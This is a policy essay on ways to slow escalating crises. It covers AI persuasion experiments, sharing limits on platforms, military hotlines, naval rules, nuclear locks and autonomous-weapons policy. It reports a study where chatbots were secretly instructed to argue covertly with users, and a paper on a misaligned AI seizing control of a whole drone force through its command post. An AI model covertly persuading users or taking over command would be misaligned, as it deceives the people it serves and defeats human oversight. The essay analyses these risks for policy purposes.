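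In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI models and people try to change volunteers' views on British policies. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who had prepared in advance and could win prizes of up to £1,000. Compared with an unrelated chat, a typed conversation with one of these debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate test, AI raised more than three times as much extra money for a charity as professional fundraisers did.

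Much of the AI's advantage came from volume. It answered in less than a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human speed and length, its effect fell by about 30 per cent, and it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. They changed speed and length together, so they can't say which mattered more. But the number of checkable claims in a conversation closely predicted how persuasive it was, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

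Among people surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

People in that study had agreed to a conversation about politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion by a chatbot that had to wait for a relevant moment. They gave 3,160 people a general-purpose chatbot. After four weeks of ordinary use, they secretly instructed some copies to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but to raise the subject only where it came up naturally. Another group used an unmodified chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

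Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, which could easily be due to chance, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a broader measure of opinion, the effects were 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations.

The covert chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics, 40 per cent of its users never had a conversation in which it mentioned the subject. If those users' opinions did not shift, the average effect on everyone else was about 0.057 standard deviations, still less than a sixth of the open conversation's effect. However, Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately, and Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up suggests that most of it would have faded.

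Covert persuasion of this kind looks too slow for a crisis that lasts days. Users might give a chatbot more chances to persuade them by asking about a war, but participants in the experiment seemed to mention the Iran war less often than jobs and the economy.

### Limits on forwarding

The messaging app WhatsApp began limiting forwards in 2018, after false rumours about child kidnappers had led to mob killings in India. It first let Indian users forward a message to only five chats at a time, and in January 2019 it applied that limit worldwide. The company said this reduced forwarding by 25 per cent. In April 2020 it set a limit of one chat at a time for messages that had already gone through at least five forwards. Within weeks, it reported a 70 per cent fall in these "highly forwarded" messages.

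WhatsApp measured both effects itself and did not say how many of the missing messages were false. People can paste a message into a new chat, which resets the count, so the 70 per cent figure may include messages that spread by another route. WhatsApp announced the fall after a few weeks, so the announcement can't show whether it lasted.

Philipe de Freitas Melo and colleagues modelled the five-chat limit in 2019, using data from public WhatsApp groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia. They treated a message like an infection passing from group to group. In the model, the limit considerably delayed a message's spread but could not stop a highly viral one.

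A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose each chat has four new readers, and one reader in ten forwards the message to as many chats as the app allows. With a limit of 20 chats, each forwarder produces 20 × 4 × 0.1 = 8 new forwarders. A limit of five reduces this to 2, and a limit of one reduces it to 0.4. If each round takes an hour, the number of people forwarding in a round passes a million after 7 hours with the limit of 20 and after 20 hours with the limit of five. With the limit of one, the message dies out.

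As in Richardson's equations, the result depends on whether the multiplier is above or below 1. But the limit applies to each act of forwarding, so a determined user can forward the message again.

### Prompts before sharing

Twitter tried a milder way to slow sharing before the US election of November 2020. From 20 October, anyone who pressed the retweet button saw a box inviting them to add a comment, though they could leave it blank and still share the post. Twitter reported that total sharing fell by 20 per cent. People wrote more comments, but 45 per cent of the additional ones were a single word of agreement. The company removed the prompt in December.

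Everyone got the prompt at the same time, so Twitter had no comparison group, and the election was also changing what people shared. Economists Daniel Ershov and Juan Morales later studied more than 160,000 tweets by US news outlets and confirmed that sharing had fallen. It fell more for left-wing outlets than for right-wing ones, so a prompt that treats every post alike can still affect political groups differently.

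Randomised experiments are better evidence of whether a moment's thought helps people reject falsehoods. In 2020 the psychologist Lisa Fazio asked 501 people how likely they were to share headlines. Those who first had to explain why a headline was true or false were less willing to share false ones, and just as willing to share true ones. A 2022 analysis by Gordon Pennycook and David Rand combined 20 experiments with 26,863 participants in total. Asking people to think about accuracy cut their stated willingness to share false headlines by about 10 per cent.

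The effects on real platforms are smaller. In a test on 33 million Facebook users, Hause Lin and colleagues ran advertisements reminding people about accuracy. Among those who had shared misinformation the week before, the advertisements reduced the chance of sharing more of it in the following hour by 2.6 per cent. On Twitter, showing three such advertisements a day for more than a week reduced it by about 4 to 6 per cent. These reductions could add up across a billion users, but they would hardly slow a single rumour during a crisis. The Facebook result covers only one hour, and the Twitter users were still seeing the advertisements, so neither result shows a lasting change in habits.

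### Corrections that arrive late

Community Notes lets users of X write corrections that appear under a post. X publishes a note only when people who usually disagree rate it helpful. This rule protects against partisan notes but delays publication. A Bloomberg analysis of false posts about the Israel–Hamas war in 2023 found that a typical note took more than seven hours to appear. A note that slow on the tariff headline would have appeared after the stock market closed for the day.

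In 2025, Isaac Slaughter and colleagues estimated the effect of notes by comparing posts that received one with similar posts that did not. Reposts fell by about 46 per cent after a note appeared, but by only about 12 per cent over the whole life of a post. These figures imply that about three-quarters of the reposts happened before the note appeared.

X began letting AI programs write notes in 2025, which could shorten the delay. But people still have to rate the notes, and removing that step would remove the main safeguard against false corrections.

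Other penalties come after a claim has spread. In March 2026 X said it would suspend users from its revenue-sharing scheme for 90 days if they posted AI-made war videos without disclosing that AI made them, according to The Debrief. The threat of suspension gives people less reason to fake a video for money, but governments and their supporters usually have other motives.

### True warnings and automated accounts

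A forwarding limit slows a true flood warning as much as a false rumour. It can also slow a correction that has to travel through the same chats. Accuracy prompts are better in this respect, since Fazio's participants remained willing to share true headlines, but the prompts slow falsehoods much less.

Governments can get around forwarding limits by sending emergency alerts directly to every phone in an area. Exempting official messages from the limits would be risky because those messages can also be false. In January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency sent a false warning of an incoming missile and took 38 minutes to correct it. Wright's tanker post and Trump's Kharg video also came from officials.

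Prompts on a screen have no effect on a program that posts through a direct connection to the platform. In 2018 Soroush Vosoughi and colleagues reported that false news had spread faster than true news on Twitter mainly because of people, and that automated accounts had sped up the spread of both about equally. Their data ended in 2017, before language models could run convincing accounts, so prompts may now miss a larger share of the traffic. Platforms can enforce a rate limit on software as well as people, but someone with 1,000 accounts gets 1,000 times the allowance. A platform could also make its own chatbot write less and more slowly. This weakened AI persuasion in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, but many users would find it annoying.

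None of these brakes would stop a trading program that reads headlines as they appear. Its owner could require two sources before it trades, but on 7 April 2025 the program would soon have had them, because Reuters was repeating CNBC and CNBC was repeating X. A program that waited for confirmation from the White House would not have bought that morning.

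## Hotlines, agreements and built-in limits on weapons

A government that receives an alarming report about a rival can also wait for confirmation, and the rival may be the best source. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to send, decode and translate. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had his final offer read out on the radio because that was quicker. The next year the two governments set up a direct line.

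### Calls between rivals

The Moscow–Washington hotline began as a pair of teleprinters, which gave each side a written text to translate and think about. Leaders first used it in a crisis in June 1967, when Israel was fighting Egypt, Syria and Jordan. They exchanged about 20 messages in six days.

On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American spy ship, the USS *Liberty*, and American carriers sent aircraft towards it. President Johnson told Moscow that the aircraft were only going to investigate. Two days later Premier Alexei Kosygin threatened military action unless Israel stopped its advance in Syria. Johnson answered within about an hour that he was pressing Israel to stop, but he also moved his Mediterranean fleet closer to Syria, where Soviet ships would notice. The fighting ended that day.

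The *Liberty* message is better evidence of the hotline's value, because it explained a military movement before Soviet commanders could mistake it for an intervention, though nobody knows whether they would have. The second exchange probably mattered less, since Israel had already captured the Golan Heights and had less reason to keep fighting.

A hotline connects the heads of military operations in the Indian and Pakistani armies. On 10 May 2025 the Pakistani officer called at 3:35 p.m. Indian time, and the two officers agreed to stop firing at 5 p.m. American officials said they had spent the previous two days talking to both governments, while India insisted that the two armies had agreed the ceasefire directly. On the American account, the officers mainly used the call to formalize a decision that politicians had already made.

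The same line had failed to stop the fighting three days earlier. According to the Indian officer, he tried to reach his counterpart after India's first strikes and got a brusque refusal and a warning that Pakistan would respond. In March 2022, India had also failed to use the line to explain that it had launched a missile into Pakistan by accident, the kind of event that a quick call can clear up.

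China has sometimes refused to talk. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon on 4 February 2023, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. China declined, saying the United States had not created the right atmosphere. The refusal had no visible military consequences, but the balloon was uncrewed and had drifted across North America for days. Chinese officials have also argued that safety arrangements encourage American ships and aircraft to come closer to China. If they believe this, better communications equipment won't make them more willing to talk.

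None of these calls would have been quick enough for a flash war. The Indian and Pakistani officers allowed 85 minutes between their call and the end of firing.

### Rules for ships that meet

Navies can also agree beforehand on how to behave, so captains have less to explain. In the 1960s, Soviet and American warships often harassed each other, and on two consecutive days in May 1967, Soviet ships collided with the destroyer USS *Walker* in the Sea of Japan. The two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972.

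It requires ships watching the other side to keep far enough away to avoid a collision. Crews must not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, or shine searchlights at their bridges. Pilots must not make mock attacks on ships. The navies also agreed to use set signals to announce manoeuvres and to give several days' notice of dangerous exercises.

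Officers from the two navies meet every year to review incidents, largely in private, so a navy can complain without a public quarrel. Captains know that a reckless manoeuvre may come up at the next meeting. The reviews continued through some of the worst years of the later Cold War.

The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones called the agreement a "quiet success" in 1985, and American naval officials reported far fewer serious incidents. During the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973, the two fleets crowded into the eastern Mediterranean and largely kept to the rules. But relations were already improving in 1972, and the two governments signed their first major nuclear arms agreements the day after this one, so comparing incidents before and after the agreement overstates its effect.

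The rules also did little to prevent deliberate acts. In February 1988 Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea after warning them to leave waters that Moscow claimed. The captains understood each other, but their governments disagreed about whether the American ships had a right to be there.

### Signals between uncrewed vessels

In a 2021 report for CNAS, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems, which would set out how states' uncrewed ships and aircraft should behave when they meet. They also suggested marking autonomous systems so that others could recognise them, and keeping them out of certain areas. These are confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness without limiting how many weapons a country has. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*,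 think it may be too early for formal AI arms control and point to these measures as another tool.

The 1972 rules are hard to transfer because they depend on a captain being able to see and interpret what the other crew is doing. An explosive boat has no gun, so it aims by steering towards a ship. It may have no crew to answer the radio or to face career consequences after a bad annual review. An enemy could also copy an agreed signal to get closer.

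Even people can misread a signal that the other side has announced. In October 1962 American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to tell a Soviet submarine, B-59, to surface. Washington had sent Moscow a description of the procedure, but it apparently never reached the crew. By several accounts the captain considered firing a nuclear torpedo until another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. For two programs to use such a signal, both navies would have to code it in before any encounter, and each would have to trust that the other had done so.

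Software can measure speed and distance more easily than it can judge intentions. Suppose two navies agreed that uncrewed boats within 10 nautical miles of a crewed ship must travel at 10 knots or less. A boat obeying the rule would take an hour to reach the ship from that boundary. One that sped up to 40 knots at the boundary would arrive in 15 minutes, but its speed would warn the crew early and fairly clearly.

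### Locks, keys and expiry times

Nuclear weapons have some of the oldest built-in limits. A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from arming a weapon without the right code. In 1962, President Kennedy ordered these locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, partly because allied troops had custody of some of the weapons. Under the two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon. In a Minuteman missile control centre, two officers must turn their keys together, from positions too far apart for one person to reach both.

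No unauthorised nuclear explosion is publicly known, but nobody knows how many there would have been without the locks. Procedures have also lapsed. In August 2007 an American bomber crew mistakenly flew six nuclear cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana, and nobody noticed that the warheads were missing for about 36 hours. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman officer, said the Air Force had long kept the launch code at eight zeros so that it wouldn't slow a launch. The Air Force denied this.

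Unlike a lock, which controls who can start an attack, limits on time and area restrict how long and where a weapon can operate afterwards, even if it can no longer receive an order to stop. A 1907 convention required unanchored naval mines to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them lost control of them. A 1996 agreement required most anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or guns to stop working within 30 days, with a second mechanism to deactivate nearly all of the rest within 120 days.

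The same idea could restrict an autonomous drone. At 120 kilometres an hour, a drone allowed to search for 30 minutes can reach any target within 60 kilometres, an area of about 11,300 square kilometres. Cutting the time to 10 minutes reduces the radius to 20 kilometres and the area to about 1,260 square kilometres, a ninth as much. An enemy can defeat a boundary on a map by sending false satellite navigation signals, but an internal clock is much harder to tamper with from outside.

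*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that autonomy is most useful where communications are cut off, but no human can step in as a fail-safe there. A built-in timer would still work, but it could not stop a drone from hitting the wrong target in its first minute.

### What US policy requires now

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), contains a version of this limit. A weapon that cannot keep to the intended time and area must end the engagement or seek the operator's input. The directive sets no maximum for either, so a commander could intend a search lasting all day. It also requires clear procedures for switching functions off, and the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

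The directive has two gaps that matter for escalation. It does not apply to cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a program that automatically struck back at an attacker's computers. The exemption from senior review also covers operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels against objects, even when the attack is not urgent or overwhelming. Armed drones guarding two rival groups of uncrewed boats would closely resemble the flash war example, and the American drones might never have gone through senior review.

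In March, the Congressional Research Service (2026) listed the January 2023 text as the latest version. The White House ordered an update in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which was due on 3 September. No newer text appears to be public, so it's unclear whether the duty to end an engagement will remain unchanged.

The memorandum calls for AI that is "steerable" and "controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. It also orders agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system on which American forces depend. That would prevent a supplier from cutting off a weapon during a battle. It would also rule out the kind of outside intervention that stopped Ukraine's drone boats in 2022.

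Congress may put some of these requirements into law. A Senate committee's draft defence bill would require ways for people to intervene or stop an action, along with fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, according to Arms Control Today. It would also create a register of failures and near misses, which could help fill the gap in records of errors that someone caught in time. But the testing office that would have to check these weapons faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

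### Adapting nuclear safeguards to AI forces

An off switch helps only if the person in charge wants to use it. In *Single points of failure in military AI command*, published by the research group Forethought, Torges (2026) considers what happens when machines replace most of the people between a top commander and the weapons. A human pilot can question or delay a strange order and refuse a plainly illegal one, but a "loyal wingman", a drone that follows a crewed aircraft, carries out its orders. If every level works like this, a hacker, a plotter or a misaligned AI system that gains control at the top may gain control of the whole force.

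Torges proposes borrowing safeguards from nuclear command. "Integrity of command" means that weapons act only on genuine orders, which cryptographic codes can help verify. "Containment" limits how much of the force any one command post can reach. "Soundness of command" means checking the order itself, for example by requiring a second person's consent or letting subordinate systems refuse illegal orders.

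Suppose one command post controls 1,000 drones and has a 1 per cent chance each year of being taken over by a hacker. Dividing the drones equally among ten posts, each with the same independent risk, leaves the expected loss at 10 drones a year. It raises the chance of losing at least 100 drones from 1 per cent to about 10 per cent but makes losing all 1,000 extremely unlikely. If all ten posts run the same flawed software, though, a hacker could still take over all of them in one attack.

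Commanders have good reason to accept codes and containment, because both protect their control. Torges expects them to resist checks on their own orders, since they would have to approve limits on themselves. The American nuclear system fits this prediction. It has locks and paired officers at lower levels, but the president can order a launch without anyone else's consent.

Codes would not help much against accidental escalation, because a swarm that mistakes sunlight for a rocket launch is acting under genuine orders. Containment would limit how many weapons were involved. Requiring a second person's consent could help before a commander switches on a large autonomous force, but it would be far too slow for each shot. Nuclear weapons are also easier to keep locked because armies almost never use them, whereas a drone unit may attack every day.

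### Promises about nuclear use

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the two countries' first joint statement of this principle. It is not a treaty, and it does not provide for inspections or define control. Neither government appears to have withdrawn it, but nothing obliges Biden's successors to follow it.

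The promise is easy for leaders to keep. AI Frontiers notes that China's "Chairman Responsibility System" gives launch authority only to the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party. A ruler who guards power that closely is unlikely to give it to software. So the statement may have recorded an existing restraint, like the call between the Indian and Pakistani officers.

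In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that every nuclear state would keep to such a limit. They cite the Soviet "dead hand" and suggest that automation might appeal to weaker states that are falling behind. Such a state may fear losing its leaders in a first strike more than losing control of a machine.

Keeping the final decision with a human also doesn't prevent AI from shaping what that person sees. A president could personally make the decision within a few minutes, based on a false warning. The Senate committee's draft would write the American side of the promise into law by banning AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. But according to Arms Control Today, the committee left out a separate proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting.

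### The Geneva talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Midway through a review conference in November 2026, 98 states supported a legally binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The convention has 128 parties (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). It works by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision.

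The conference ended on 21 November without starting treaty negotiations. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling its legal status. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the result to American and Russian opposition. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports that an expert group will continue drafting until 2028 and recommend whether the text should be binding (*自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず*, 2026).

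According to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, the Pentagon is working to a faster timetable and wants its new command to reach initial operating capability by 1 October 2027. Supporters of a treaty could negotiate elsewhere without the objectors, as they did for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined that ban, and a treaty without them would do little to prevent a clash between their forces.

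### A circuit breaker for weapons

Brown, Gould and Hamilton's proposal for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law would need the agreement of those same countries. The proposal would measure escalation by factors such as the number of combatants, the spread of the fighting and the variety of weapons. If the measure rose too quickly, AI systems on every side would pause or scale back offensive action. Surveillance would continue, so commanders could see what was happening.

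These measures suit a battle that grows over hours. Two swarms could destroy each other in 30 seconds without adding a combatant or opening a new front. A circuit breaker for that situation would have to count something that changes faster, such as shots fired.

Both sides would then need the same count of shots. If the breaker trips at 20 shots in a minute, and one navy's sensors record 20 while the other's miss some and record only 14, only the first navy's weapons stop. A neutral body could keep a single count, but it would need live data from both forces, and neither is likely to provide it. Letting either government trigger the breaker would remove the need for a shared count, but a government could then use it whenever it was losing. The American memorandum also seems to forbid any arrangement that lets an adversary disable US systems.

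It would be hard to verify that a rival had installed the breaker. Fujimoto and Benz point out that arms inspectors have relied on physical measurements. Under a 1987 treaty, for example, they used neutron readings to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same. No equivalent test exists for AI, and a navy could replace the software an hour after the inspectors left. A joint rehearsal would show that the breaker could work, but not that it would still be switched on in a war.

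An enemy might also exploit the pause. In ten minutes, a warship at 30 knots covers about 9 kilometres and a boat at 40 knots about 12, but a cruise missile flying at 880 kilometres an hour covers about 147. A short pause therefore gives ships little chance to improve their position, but it must still let both sides shoot down missiles already in flight. Brown, Gould and Hamilton accept that defenders might suffer some short-term losses and think this better than a wider war, though a government whose ships were at risk might disagree.

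A navy could limit its own weapons without any treaty. If each of 20 armed boats may fire two shots before a person has to authorise more, a mistake can produce at most 40 shots from that side. The limit works whether or not rivals verify it. But an enemy who learned of it could send 40 cheap decoys to use up those shots.

A ten-minute pause would also be too short for most diplomacy, since Johnson took about an hour to answer Kosygin. But in an 85-minute pause, the time between the Indian–Pakistani call and the agreed end of firing, a 40-knot boat could travel 57 nautical miles. Rivals could instead agree on ten-minute pauses that renew automatically as long as neither side's vessels move closer, which both could check by radar.
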